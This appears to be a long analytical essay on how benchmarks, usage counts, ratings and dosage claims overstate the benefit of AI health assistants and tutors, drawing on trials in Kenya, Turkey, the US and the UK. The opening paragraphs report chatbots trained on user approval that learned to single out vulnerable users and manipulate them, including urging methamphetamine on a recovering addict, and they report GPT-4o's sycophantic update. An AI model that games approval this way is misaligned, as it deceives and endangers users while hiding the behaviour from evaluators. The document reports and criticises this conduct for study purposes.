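Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, demonstrated an extreme form of metric gaming. They trained chatbots on approval from simulated users, some of whom were seeking a therapist's support. In one conversation, a trained chatbot told a recovering addict to take a small amount of methamphetamine to get through the week. Even when only 2 per cent of the simulated users were open to manipulation, the chatbots learned to recognise them and behaved normally with everyone else. An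 average rating or a spot check of ordinary conversations would probably have missed the problem. Filtering out bad answers during training helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. Because the users were themselves language models, the study shows that approval training can produce manipulation but gives little evidence of how often this happens in real products.

A milder version reached users in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model too flattering, then withdrew it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward, and that this and other changes had probably weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. Comparisons with small groups of users had looked positive before the release. Some expert testers had felt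 that the model was slightly off, but the release process included no test for sycophancy. OpenAI promised to add one and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release.

OpenAI later made sycophancy part of the reward. According to its GPT-5 system card (August 2025), the company scored answers to typical user conversations for sycophancy and trained the model to lower that score. In its own tests, the score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. The training and the test targeted much the same thing, so the fall shows that the model learned to avoid answers that OpenAI's method would score as sycophantic. It does not show how often the model still agrees with mistaken patients in ways that the method fails to detect.

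## When the model passes the exam but the user is not helped

Tests such as HealthBench score what a model writes, but a patient's health also depends on what the patient tells the model, how they interpret its answer and what they do afterwards. Evidence about health assistants therefore comes in levels. Each level covers something the one below leaves out, and usually takes more resources to collect.

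| Evidence | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | The model's choice among fixed answers | Finding out the facts from a patient |
| Simulated patients | The model's conversation with another model | How real people describe symptoms and use advice |
| Real users | What people decide after using the model | Whether the decision improves their health |
| Clinician-rated errors | The care recorded in the notes | Whether the patient recovers |
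| Patient health | Recovery, complications, death | Rare or late effects, unless the study is very large or long |

Much of the published evidence comes from tests of medical knowledge, which are the weakest evidence that a model helps users. Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?* cites a review in which only 5 per cent of studies evaluating medical language models used real patient data. Most of the studies tested medical knowledge. The most widely used exam, MedQA, takes its questions from medical licensing exams. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) describes MedQA's English test set, which has 1,273 questions with four options each, as suitable for a controlled comparison but not as a comprehensive measure of clinical reasoning.

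An exam question gives the model a finished summary of the case. Somebody has already asked about the symptoms, left out most of what doesn't matter and put the rest in medical language. A person at home with a bad headache has to work out alone which symptoms matter and how to describe them.

### Ten scenarios and 1,298 people

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether language models help people with that task. They recruited 1,298 UK adults and gave each up to two of ten written scenarios, which ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Participants chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that influenced their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant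 conditions.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. The researchers collected 600 answers from each of the four groups and also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

On their own, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases, while people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent. The models chose the right level of care in 56.3 per cent of cases, and people using them did so in fewer than 44.2 per cent.

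The paper's abstract describes both results as no better than the control group's. The groups showed no detectable difference on the level of care, but the people using AI did significantly worse at naming relevant conditions. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, which implies a success rate of up to about 48 per cent for that group.

### Where the conversations failed

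The loss happened in two stages. During the conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition about 69 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent when they had the whole scenario. Participants then did not include about half of those suggestions in their final answers.

The first loss came largely from missing information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read, the opening message contained only part of what the model needed. In seven of those 16, the participant added more symptoms later. Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be related to stress, which limited how useful the model's reply could be.

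The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, a model gave someone in Britain an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number.

The second loss occurred when participants chose among the model's suggestions. A model suggested 2.21 conditions on average, of which 34 per cent were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7 per cent were relevant, so they did only slightly better than if they had chosen from the suggestions at random. A model that mentions the right diagnosis among several wrong ones can get credit on a benchmark without giving its user much help.

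The participants were not ill, and this could have affected the results in either direction. Someone with a real headache can notice new symptoms and answer questions about them, but may also be frightened and in pain. The experiment measures how well people pass on and use information about a written case, which is only part of what they do when they are sick.

### Why exams and simulated patients did not predict it

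To test whether exam scores would have predicted users' poor results, the researchers selected 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in their scenarios. The models usually reached the human pass mark of about 60 per cent. Their scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with the same model on the same condition. In several cases, a model scored above 80 per cent on the exam while its users scored below 20 per cent.

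Tests with simulated patients can overstate how well a model helps real users, even though simulated patients also have to hold a conversation with it. Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play a patient with no medical knowledge, gave it a scenario and let it consult each of the three models. It named a relevant condition in 60.7 per cent of 300 conversations, nearly twice the rate of the human participants.

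The simulation gave an average that was too high, and it also barely showed which scenarios were hard for people. When simulated patients were 10 percentage points better at choosing the level of care in one scenario than in another, human participants were only about 2 to 3 points better. There was no detectable relationship between simulated and human performance in naming conditions.

One reason is probably that a single model played every patient. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or all ten chose the wrong one. Real participants' choices varied far more. The instructions also required the simulated patient to put the scenario into everyday language, but included nothing that would lead it to forget a symptom, focus on the wrong one or distrust the reply.

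These comparisons mostly show that tests failed to predict which scenarios would cause trouble. Anyone choosing between models also needs to know whether a better score identifies a better assistant, which the study could hardly establish with only three models. Its results on this question are not encouraging. Command R+ was the weakest of the three at naming conditions on its own. In conversation it was the most likely to mention a relevant one, yet its users listed the fewest.

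### What newer models and benchmarks add

Participants used the models between August and October 2024, and current models are much stronger. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the experiment with 2026 models. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but were unsure whether people using them would do better too.

A larger study suggests that redesigning the conversation can reduce the first loss. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 users of Google's Fitbit app, all of whom had described real symptoms, to one of five versions of an assistant. One version let the user lead the conversation. The other four drew out more information, most of them by interviewing the user before offering possible diagnoses. These four were on average about 28 per cent more accurate than the user-led one. An answer counted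 as accurate if the assistant's top five diagnoses included the one the user reported receiving from a health professional.

That measure does not capture the second loss, because a user may still ignore the right diagnosis or choose the wrong one from a list of five. Only 1,228 participants reported a professional diagnosis, and some may already have known it when they described their symptoms. The assistant ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the study did not test 2026 models either.

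Patient-facing benchmarks published in 2026 test more recent models and cover more than medical knowledge. In *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), from a team at Amazon, the assistant can read a patient's record, book appointments and handle prescriptions in a simulated clinic. A patient might ask for a routine appointment while having symptoms that need urgent attention. An assistant that books the appointment correctly completes the task but loses marks if it doesn't ask how serious the symptoms are.

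Across 1,200 scenarios, the weakest of ten models handled urgency acceptably in 32 per cent of conversations and the strongest in 88 per cent. A panel of language models scored the conversations, and its scores were within a point of clinicians' ratings on a five-point scale 79 to 93 per cent of the time. The panel therefore scores much as clinicians do, but the simulated patients may still not talk like real ones, which was the problem with the earlier simulation.

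Scores can also depend on the test format. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) reports that five models judged urgency correctly 63.6 per cent of the time in a format that restricted their answers and 70.1 per cent in a more natural one. Two models could therefore score six points apart because their developers tested them in different formats.

Better models still make dangerous mistakes on written questions. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared GPT-5.5 with two other models on patients' questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 did best, but all three sometimes underestimated urgency and made major safety errors, especially in acute and high-risk cases.

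### Decision support in Nairobi clinics

The top two rungs come from Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship. Penda built AI Consult, a tool that uses GPT-4o to check the officer's notes as they type. It shows green for no concern, yellow for advice and red for a serious problem that the officer has to acknowledge.

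*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without the tool. OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the 108 physicians who rated a sample of the notes without knowing which group each note came from. The physicians found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors with the tool. The reduction in treatment errors amounts to about one fewer visit with such an error for every 14 visits.

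When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8 per cent of those in the AI group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, and only about 39 per cent of patients answered. Patients' later behaviour was a poor guide to the quality of their care. Those who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek help elsewhere than those who received only appropriate ones (7.9 against 12.3 per cent), perhaps because they had got the medicines they wanted.

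Physicians who rate notes can only judge what an officer wrote down. AI Consult prompts officers to write more, and by the end of the study their notes were about a fifth longer than those of colleagues without the tool. Some of the fall in errors may therefore reflect better record-keeping rather than better care.

Penda also made the tool's own alerts a target. Managers tracked how many visits ended with a red alert still showing, and told officers how they ranked against their colleagues. Among officers with the tool, the share fell from 35–40 per cent to 20 per cent. It stayed at about 40 per cent among officers without the tool, for whom the software recorded alerts but did not show them. An officer could in principle clear an alert by rewording the notes. Physicians found treatment errors in 68 per cent of visits that ended with a red treatment alert and 34 per cent of those that ended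 with a green one. But this comparison pooled officers with and without the tool, so it can't show whether the link was as strong once officers were under pressure to clear alerts.

The measured fall in treatment errors was also larger when GPT-4.1 rated the notes (21.5 per cent) than when physicians did (12.7 per cent). Korom and colleagues mention Goodhart's law as a possible reason, because the officers had been writing notes for a language model to check.

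### The randomised trial

A later trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), followed patients more closely. It randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, and being harmed by a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. Experts who did not know each patient's group decided which cases counted as failures.

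Treatment failed for 2.2 per cent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 per cent in the control group. The groups were unevenly spread across clinics. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were lower with AI, at 0.77 times those in the control group. The 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 0.55 to 1.08. Since this range includes 1, which means no difference, the trial did not establish a benefit.

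The trial by Agweyu and colleagues neither showed nor ruled out a reduction in failures. They estimate that the effect lies between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. They designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, and calculate that detecting a modest difference in rare events such as hospital admission or death would take more than 100,000 patients.

Expert ratings of the notes did improve. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with AI, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. The trial found no clear change in correct antibiotic use or in starting treatment for high blood pressure, but these estimates were imprecise. The notes may have improved more than the care did, or the care may have improved too little to affect recovery within two weeks.

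Like the members of the public, officers left good advice unused. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92 per cent of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5 per cent of cases, partly in 57.3 per cent and not at all in 23.2 per cent.

Written cases had suggested a larger benefit. In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026) asked five models and 51 Kenyan doctors to respond to cases written by local nurses. On a five-point scale for following medical guidelines, the doctors averaged 2.86 and the models between 4.25 and 4.72. The doctors were mostly in their first year of practice and none of the models was GPT-4o, so the two studies are not directly comparable. They also measure different things. The written cases compare a model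 with a clinician, whereas a clinic needs to know whether clinicians do better with the model than without it.

Fourteen days may be too short to see some benefits. Michigan Public (2026) describes a Penda officer who credits AI Consult with helping her detect an infant's heart defect, which a specialist later confirmed. Missing the defect might not have caused a treatment failure within two weeks. One case cannot show how often this happens, but it is a reason to follow patients longer.

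### Benchmarks for tutors

Evidence about an AI tutor can be arranged in the same way, from subject exams, to tests with simulated pupils, to what real pupils know months later. Benchmarks of teaching quality typically give a model a pupil's mistake or part of a lesson and score its next reply. Teachers or language models check whether the reply identifies the mistake, offers a useful hint, avoids giving away the answer and suits the pupil's level.

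These criteria improve on a test of whether the model can do the sum itself, since a tutor that gives away every answer could get full marks on that test. But they still describe only the tutor's behaviour. A pupil may ignore an excellent hint, or follow it and forget the method by the following week. To find out whether the scores are linked to learning, researchers would need to run trials of several tutors with different benchmark scores, as they would for the mastery meter.

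### What a screening test has to predict

Defenders of benchmarks reply that benchmarks are screening tools. A developer cannot run a trial of every version, and it would be irresponsible to try a model on patients if it fails to recognise emergencies in a written test. This is a good argument for using benchmarks to reject the weakest models, but it gives less support to approving the rest. A benchmark is also no use for screening if every model passes it.

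To be a useful screen, a benchmark would have to identify assistants that lead real users to unsafe decisions. Suppose researchers test 20 assistants with users and find five unsafe. A benchmark that rejects those five and three safe ones would still be useful, because the remaining 12 are all safe. A benchmark that rejects only two of the five would pass 18 assistants, three of them unsafe.

To justify using a benchmark to choose the best assistant, researchers would need to show that differences in score predict differences in how well users do, across many models and in studies that weren't used to build the benchmark. Buyse and colleagues hold medical surrogates to the same standard. Researchers would also have to repeat the check once developers began training on the benchmark, because training can raise a score without improving the advice, as with rubric rewards.

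## Usage and satisfaction counted as benefit

Once a product is in use, its maker has evidence that is easier to gather than benchmark scores, because the software already logs every visit, message and star rating. The company can report how much people use and like a tool without testing what it does for them. Buyers also look at these figures, and Germany counts use and satisfaction when it judges the health apps its insurers pay for. Low use is informative, because a tutor that nobody opens cannot teach anyone, but high use is much harder to interpret.

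### What the figures count

| Figure | How software usually builds it | How it can rise without benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes | Adds up the time a user is active | Confusing explanations slow the user down |
| Messages | Counts everything the user sends | The tutor asks more questions that need one-word replies |
| Streak | Counts consecutive days with some minimum activity | The user does the easiest task each night to keep the streak |
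| Problems finished | Counts correct final answers | Hints give the answers away |
| Rating | Averages the scores of users who respond | Dissatisfied users leave and stop rating |

Most of these figures can also fall when a product improves. A clearer explanation of fractions takes fewer minutes and prompts fewer messages.

The number of practice problems students finish can be a misleading measure of learning. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) describes an experiment in which high school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse in later exams without it. A version that gave only tutoring-style guidance avoided this harm.

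Ratings have a different weakness, because people often mistake ease for understanding. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (Kobler, Clemson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten recent papers that tested language-model tutors with real students. Nine relied on satisfaction surveys and students' own reports of how much they had learned. In a separate dataset where students rated each reply, the paper found no correlation between satisfaction and how well the conversation served its teaching purpose.

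### What a dosage claim compares

Companies often link use to results by recommending a dosage, such as 30 minutes a week, and comparing the test scores of pupils who reached it with those of pupils who did not. But pupils who follow the recommendation may differ from the rest in ways that affect their scores.

Suppose 1,000 pupils have access to the fractions tutor, and it has no effect at all. Of these, 200 are highly motivated and average 70 marks on the final test, while the other 800 average 60. The standard deviation is 20 marks. If 120 of the motivated pupils and 80 of the others use the tutor for 30 minutes a week, the users average

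(120 × 70 + 80 × 60) ÷ 200 = 66 marks.

The remaining 800 pupils average 61. The company can truthfully report that pupils who used the tutor as recommended scored 0.25 SD higher.

Now suppose it recommends an hour a week, which only 42 motivated pupils and 8 others manage.

| Recommended dosage | Pupils who reach it | Their average | Everyone else's average | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
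| 30 minutes a week | 20% | 66.0 | 61.0 | 0.25 SD |
| 60 minutes a week | 5% | 68.4 | 61.7 | 0.34 SD |

The apparent increase in benefit when the dosage doubles is due entirely to the share of motivated pupils, who make up 60 per cent of those who reach the lower dosage and 84 per cent of those who reach the higher one. A buyer could easily mistake this increase for proof that the tutor works.

A randomised trial would avoid this error if it compared all pupils offered the tutor, whether or not they used it, with all those not offered it. Each half of the 1,000 pupils would contain about 100 motivated ones and average about 62, so the apparent effect would disappear.

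Without random assignment, researchers can compare students who had similar scores the year before. This controls for motivation that already showed in those scores, but not for a student who became keener this year or a teacher who improved. Yamkovenko, who heads efficacy research at Khan Academy, a non-profit maths practice site, describes a more careful method in *Isolating the Impact of EdTech in Real-World Classrooms*. His team and university researchers followed about 200,000 American students over three years and compared each student's results in different years. They also replaced each student's minutes of use with the average for the rest of the class, so that a student's own enthusiasm could not explain the result.

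The method could still mislead if classes practised more in years when something else also improved. Better teaching in general should have raised reading scores too, so the team checked those and found no link with changes in maths practice. They concluded that practice helped, even at the average of 10 to 15 minutes a week.

### The five-percent problem

Education Next's *The 5 Percent Problem* (2024), by Laurence Holt, collected the headline results of several maths programs. The reported effects were 0.26 SD for Khan Academy, 0.22 for i-Ready, 0.20 for DreamBox and 0.14 for IXL, all for students who used the program as recommended. In the Khan Academy study, which covered 99 districts, 4.7 per cent of students used the program as recommended. Holt reports that the share was similarly low for the other products.

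Even if the whole 0.26 SD were a real effect, a typical school would benefit little. If 4.7 per cent of pupils gained 0.26 SD and the rest nothing, the average gain would be about 0.01 SD.

The effect is probably smaller too. Oreopoulos and Low report that Yamkovenko's study found an effect of 0.0047 SD per hour of practice in a year. Thirty minutes a week for 36 weeks is 18 hours, which implies about 0.08 SD, a third of the headline figure. The comparison is rough because some of the 4.7 per cent practised for more than 30 minutes a week, but it suggests how much of a dosage result can come from who the users are.

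The heaviest users are sometimes the pupils who need help least. Holt cites a study of another program, Zearn, in Washington, DC, in which the heaviest users were more likely to come from high-income areas and less likely to be at risk of falling behind. The Khan Academy study found no such pattern. The DreamBox study found that differences in usage depended more on teachers and schools than on pupils' preferences, so motivation is not always the main reason for them.

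Buyers often can't see how much pupils use a tool or how well it works. American rules on federal funding for low-performing schools require evidence from at least 300 students, but don't require the evidence to show what share of all users those students represent. Digital Promise's *What Does EdTech Recommended Dosage Look Like in Real Classrooms?* notes that many products do not publish a recommended dosage, and that fewer than a third of school districts report collecting data on how often pupils use their tools or how well the tools work.

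An analyst may reasonably use a dosage comparison to find out whether a product works when pupils use it properly. The comparison becomes gaming when a company knows that it overstates the product's effect but presents the result as what a school should expect.

### Goblins and the choice of threshold

Goblins is a maths practice site whose AI tutor helps pupils by text, voice and shared whiteboard. In the 2025–26 school year, about 6,000 middle school pupils in Deer Valley, Arizona, had access to it. A University of Maryland study led by Jing Liu found that pupils who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 SD higher on a standardised test than similar pupils who used it less or not at all (Barshay, 2026, *Same researcher, opposite results*).

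Accelerate, the non-profit that commissioned the study, equated this to about three extra months of learning. But nobody assigned pupils to Goblins at random, so the study cannot show that the site caused the difference. The bias could run in either direction. Keen pupils may have solved more problems, but the district also encouraged teachers to use Goblins with struggling pupils. Accelerate hopes to commission a randomised trial. Its *Classroom AI Is Finally Being Put to the Test* (2026) makes the general point that a tool students and teachers like does not necessarily improve learning.

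Among the same pupils in the same year, about half reached two problems a week on Goblins, but only 6 per cent used it for at least half an hour a week, the more usual recommendation. Goblins therefore appears to escape the five-percent problem only on the first measure.

Goblins' publicity compares its figures with Khan Academy's using different thresholds. In *What Makes Goblins So Engaging?*, Altman, the company's chief executive, writes that 55 per cent of pupils reached 0.26 SD of growth, against 4.7 per cent at Khan Academy. Elsewhere, Goblins makes a different claim, that the same 55 per cent reached the level of use linked to such gains, and calls this about twelve times Khan Academy's reach. But Khan Academy's 4.7 per cent used its site for at least 30 minutes a week, while Goblins' threshold was two problems, which it estimates take about five minutes. At 30 minutes a week, the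 figures are 6 per cent for Goblins and 4.7 per cent for Khan Academy.

A low threshold can be legitimate. Barshay points to ASSISTments, an older maths platform that produced strong results with fairly small amounts of practice assigned by teachers. If two problems a week do raise scores by 0.11 SD, reaching half the pupils would be a considerable achievement. But the threshold needs to be fixed before anyone sees the scores, because a company that can try several will tend to report the one that gives the most flattering result.

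### What the Khanmigo trial found

Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, gives hints and asks questions but withholds answers. Oreopoulos and Low tested it for two years in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, with pupils who were behind in maths and already attended daily remedial sessions. Within each school, randomly selected year groups used Khan Academy with Khanmigo. The others continued their usual remedial work, which often included other practice software.

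Pupils in the chosen year groups gained about 0.06 SD per school year, and about 0.08 SD in the second year, when they practised more. The gain per term was statistically significant, but the annual figure for both years combined narrowly missed significance. Each hour of practice added 0.0072 SD, within the range that the earlier Khan Academy study found without AI. The trial had no group that used Khan Academy without Khanmigo, so it cannot isolate the tutor's contribution, but practice alone would be enough to explain the gains.

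A count of users would have made the tutor look like a success, since 96 per cent of the 563 pupils whose messages the researchers could analyse tried it. The median pupil, however, sent it a message on only a third of practice days and in 17 per cent of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Nor did all the messages involve much thought:

| Type of message | Share |
|---|---|
| Bare answers to Khanmigo's questions | 39.4% |
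| Clicks on suggested prompts | 24.2% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| Low effort, such as "idk" or asking for the answer | 12.6% |
| Off-task, such as asking for a joke | 9.3% |

A bare answer may still be part of learning, because Khanmigo's questions invite short replies.

The trial also gives some evidence on which usage figures are worth tracking. Among pupils with access, each extra skill mastered per week was associated with a test score 0.015 SD higher. Each extra chat was associated with a score 0.006 SD higher, but this link disappeared once the researchers took mastered skills into account. Minutes also added no information beyond mastered skills, although pupils need time to master them. The trial did not randomise how much pupils chatted or how many skills they mastered, so these are correlations. They still suggest that Khan Academy's mastery count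 was a better proxy than its chat count.

In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan prefers a larger figure from the study, 0.14 SD, which is the estimated effect of a full year's participation. Many pupils left the remedial sessions as they improved, and in the second year the average pupil in the chosen year groups was enrolled for about 61 per cent of the time. Dividing that year's gain of 0.084 SD by 0.61 gives about 0.14. Because the calculation starts from a comparison of randomly assigned groups, it is much sounder than a comparison of heavy and light users. It could be too high if pupils who had left still benefited from their earlier practice. For a school estimating the average gain across all the pupils it enrols, 0.084 SD is still the better figure.

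### Engagement as a real constraint

Oreopoulos and Low's conclusion supports measuring engagement. Pupils had free software, time set aside to use it and a teacher present, yet most rarely asked for help. A better tutor would make little difference to pupils who don't use it. A developer who looked only at test scores would not know whether the tutor gave bad help or hardly any.

A Stanford study of an AI reading tutor had the same problem. According to Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026), the researchers randomly assigned children in two school districts to use the tutor alone or with a person who encouraged them. The goal was two 30-minute sessions a week. Children working alone averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in the other, and encouragement added only one to four minutes. Reading scores did not differ meaningfully between the groups.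 Carly Robinson, who led the study, said that use fell too far short of the intended amount to show whether the tutor works.

In LA School Report's *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says*, Susanna Loeb, who runs a Stanford centre on tutoring, said that researchers' biggest finding is low take-up. The chief executive of Amira, which sells an AI reading tutor, replied that many independent teams had found its product effective.

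These findings justify using engagement to diagnose a problem, but it is riskier to reward engagement, for example by training a tutor on it. In January 2026, Khan Academy made Khanmigo open automatically soon after a page loaded. This would have sharply increased a count of open chat windows, but Oreopoulos and Low detected no change in how often pupils wrote to the tutor. Barshay (2026), in *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either*, reports that Khan also plans to give pupils credit for using the tutor after a mistake, by letting a second attempt with its help count as one of five correct answers. This may well bring more pupils to the tutor when they need it, but it could also weaken the mastery count, since some of the correct answers counted would no longer be the pupil's own work.

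### Pupils who game the tutor

Pupils were gaming tutoring software long before chatbots. In 2004, Ryan Baker and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University published a study of classrooms using a maths tutor that offered step-by-step hints. Some pupils asked for hint after hint until the software gave the answer, or tried possible answers in turn. The pupils who did this most learned substantially less than those who never did, even after the researchers allowed for prior knowledge. Other ways of wasting time, such as chatting to a neighbour, had a much weaker link with poor learning.

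Usage data would tend to rank these pupils the wrong way round. A child who chats to a friend finishes fewer problems and looks disengaged, while a child who clicks through the hints stays active and gets a series of correct answers. A company that reports those answers as evidence of learning may simply have been misled by the pupil's gaming of the tutor.

Some of this behaviour comes from confusion. Holt describes a pupil who clicked each answer in turn because she did not understand the question, and the program offered no way to look up the words. Penalties can also discourage pupils from using help. In another classroom, the software treated watching an explanatory video as taking a hint and deducted points, so few pupils watched the videos.

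Kobler and colleagues analysed 12,650 messages in 500 chatbot conversations from university courses and found that students mainly used the tools to get answers, although most were designed to guide them through questions. When a tool was optional, use clustered around deadlines, with 59 per cent of a semester's interactions in a single exam week. When it was part of the course, students often pasted in assignment questions word for word. A usage dashboard would show both patterns as healthy use.

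The researchers had a language model score each exchange for signs such as asking for a solution or ignoring a hint. Its scores agreed with human judges about as well as the judges agreed with each other. Scoring a whole conversation at once worked much less well, because a long conversation can look like a discussion even when the student keeps pressing for the answer. The study did not measure learning, and a student who asks for a solution may go on to study it, but the results show that a long conversation is poor evidence of the kind of learning a tutor was built for.

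### Use of mental health apps and chatbots

In health, the classic warning about dosage comparisons comes from figures published in 1980 from the Coronary Drug Project, a heart drug trial. Among men given a placebo, about 15 per cent of those who took at least four fifths of their capsules died within five years, compared with 28 per cent of those who took fewer. The capsules contained no drug, so the difference must have come from the men themselves.

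Mental health apps raise the same problem. Baumel and colleagues (2019) found that the median app still had only about 3 per cent of its users after 30 days. Those who stay may be more motivated or have found that the app suits them. Others leave because they have recovered, and measuring success by retention counts their departure as a failure.

Gan and colleagues (2021) pooled studies of digital mental health programmes and found that people who engaged more tended to improve more, though the correlation was modest. Heavy use of general-purpose chatbots can instead accompany worse outcomes. Fang and colleagues (2025) followed 981 adults who used ChatGPT for four weeks, and those who used it most each day were lonelier and socialised less at the end. The study randomly assigned whether participants typed or spoke and what they discussed, but not how long they used it, so lonely people may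 simply have talked to it more.

A trial needs a suitable comparison group to show whether an app relieves symptoms. Many trials compare users with people on a waiting list, who know they are getting no help. Any improvement that comes from expecting help, or from spending time on one's problems each day, then counts as an effect of the app. In an active comparison, the other group also does something, such as reading a self-help book or using a different app.

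The measured benefit of an app depends heavily on what it is compared with. Firth and colleagues (2017) pooled 18 randomised trials of apps for depressive symptoms and found an effect of 0.56 SD against inactive comparisons such as waiting lists, but 0.22 SD against active ones. Linardon and colleagues (2024) analysed 176 trials and put the effect on depression at 0.28 SD across all types of comparison. The apps therefore seem to help somewhat, but they can look more than twice as effective against a waiting list as against an active comparison.

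There is less evidence on chatbots. Heinz and colleagues (2025) tested Therabot, a generative AI chatbot, in a trial of 210 adults. Users spent more than six hours with it on average, and their symptoms of depression and anxiety fell more than those of people on a waiting list. The hours show that people were willing to use it, but the trial cannot separate the effect of its advice from the effect of regular attention.

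He and colleagues (2022) used stronger comparisons in a trial with 148 Chinese students who had depressive symptoms. One group used a chatbot based on cognitive behavioural therapy for a week, another read an e-book about depression and a third talked to a general-purpose chatbot. The therapy chatbot reduced depressive symptoms more than either alternative, although its advantage was smaller a month later. Since the third group also talked to a chatbot, conversation alone is unlikely to explain the result.

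None of these trials randomised the amount of use, so they don't show whether persuading someone to spend longer with an app would help. A trial could test this by giving everyone the same app, sending reminders to a random half, and measuring everyone's symptoms, including those of people who stopped using it.

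## Test scores that overstate learning

Test scores can rise by more than learning does, although people usually trust them more than a count of minutes or a star rating because pupils at least have to show what they know. Pupils may have the tool's help during the test, the test may be unusually close to what the tool practises, or the tool may drill the kinds of question that often appear in a familiar exam.

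### Scores earned with the tool's help

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail the GPT-4 experiment that Oreopoulos and Low summarise. In autumn 2023, nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes at a large high school in Turkey took part in four 90-minute maths sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised on set problems, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem was conceptually very similar to one of the practice problems. The practice and the exam both counted towards pupils' grades, so they had a reason to try in each.

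The researchers varied only the help available during practice. Some classes had their textbook and notes. Others had GPT Base, an ordinary GPT-4 chat window. A third group had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but was instructed to give hints rather than answers. Its instructions also included the correct solutions and a list of common mistakes from the school's teachers.

The 2024 working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives estimates that imply these average marks out of 100:

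| Help during practice | Practice mark | Exam mark |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice marks by 48 per cent but lowered exam marks by 17 per cent, or about 0.2 SD. GPT Tutor raised practice marks by 127 per cent but left exam marks practically unchanged. Given the margin of error, GPT Tutor is unlikely to have raised exam marks by more than about two marks. A mastery meter based on the practice problems would have shown a large gain for pupils who had learned no more than those with a textbook.

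Bastani and colleagues conclude that the harm came mainly from pupils using GPT Base as a crutch, rather than from its errors. When the researchers asked it "What is the answer?", the message pupils sent most often, it answered correctly only 51 per cent of the time. On problems where it tended to reason wrongly, pupils who used it did much worse in practice, but they lost no detectable extra marks on the matching exam problem.

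Pupils who used GPT Base did not realise they had learned less, and those who used GPT Tutor wrongly believed they had done better in the exam. A satisfaction survey would therefore have supported the practice marks. The chatbots also narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger pupils during practice, but not in the exam. A company could have used accurate practice data to claim that its product reduced inequality.

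The experiment was run at one school with a 2023 model. Pupils took the exam straight after practice, so the results show what they could do minutes later, but not how much any group remembered months later.

### The Maryland trial

A newer trial also reported lower results, but it is much harder to interpret. Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, tested a study assistant that the University of Maryland had built on GPT-4o. It answers students' questions using material from their own courses. The trial ran in autumn 2025 with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors. The researchers grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses, then randomly chose which of them would offer the assistant.

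Among sections of the same course, access to the assistant lowered final grades by 0.37 SD and participation on the course website, such as discussion posts, quizzes and submitted assignments, by 0.90 SD. When the researchers also included similar courses, grades fell by 0.27 SD. Another version of the paper, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, reports this second estimate as 0.29 SD, significant only at the 10 per cent level. Homework scores did not improve, so the trial does not repeat the Turkish pattern, in which practice scores rose and exam scores fell.

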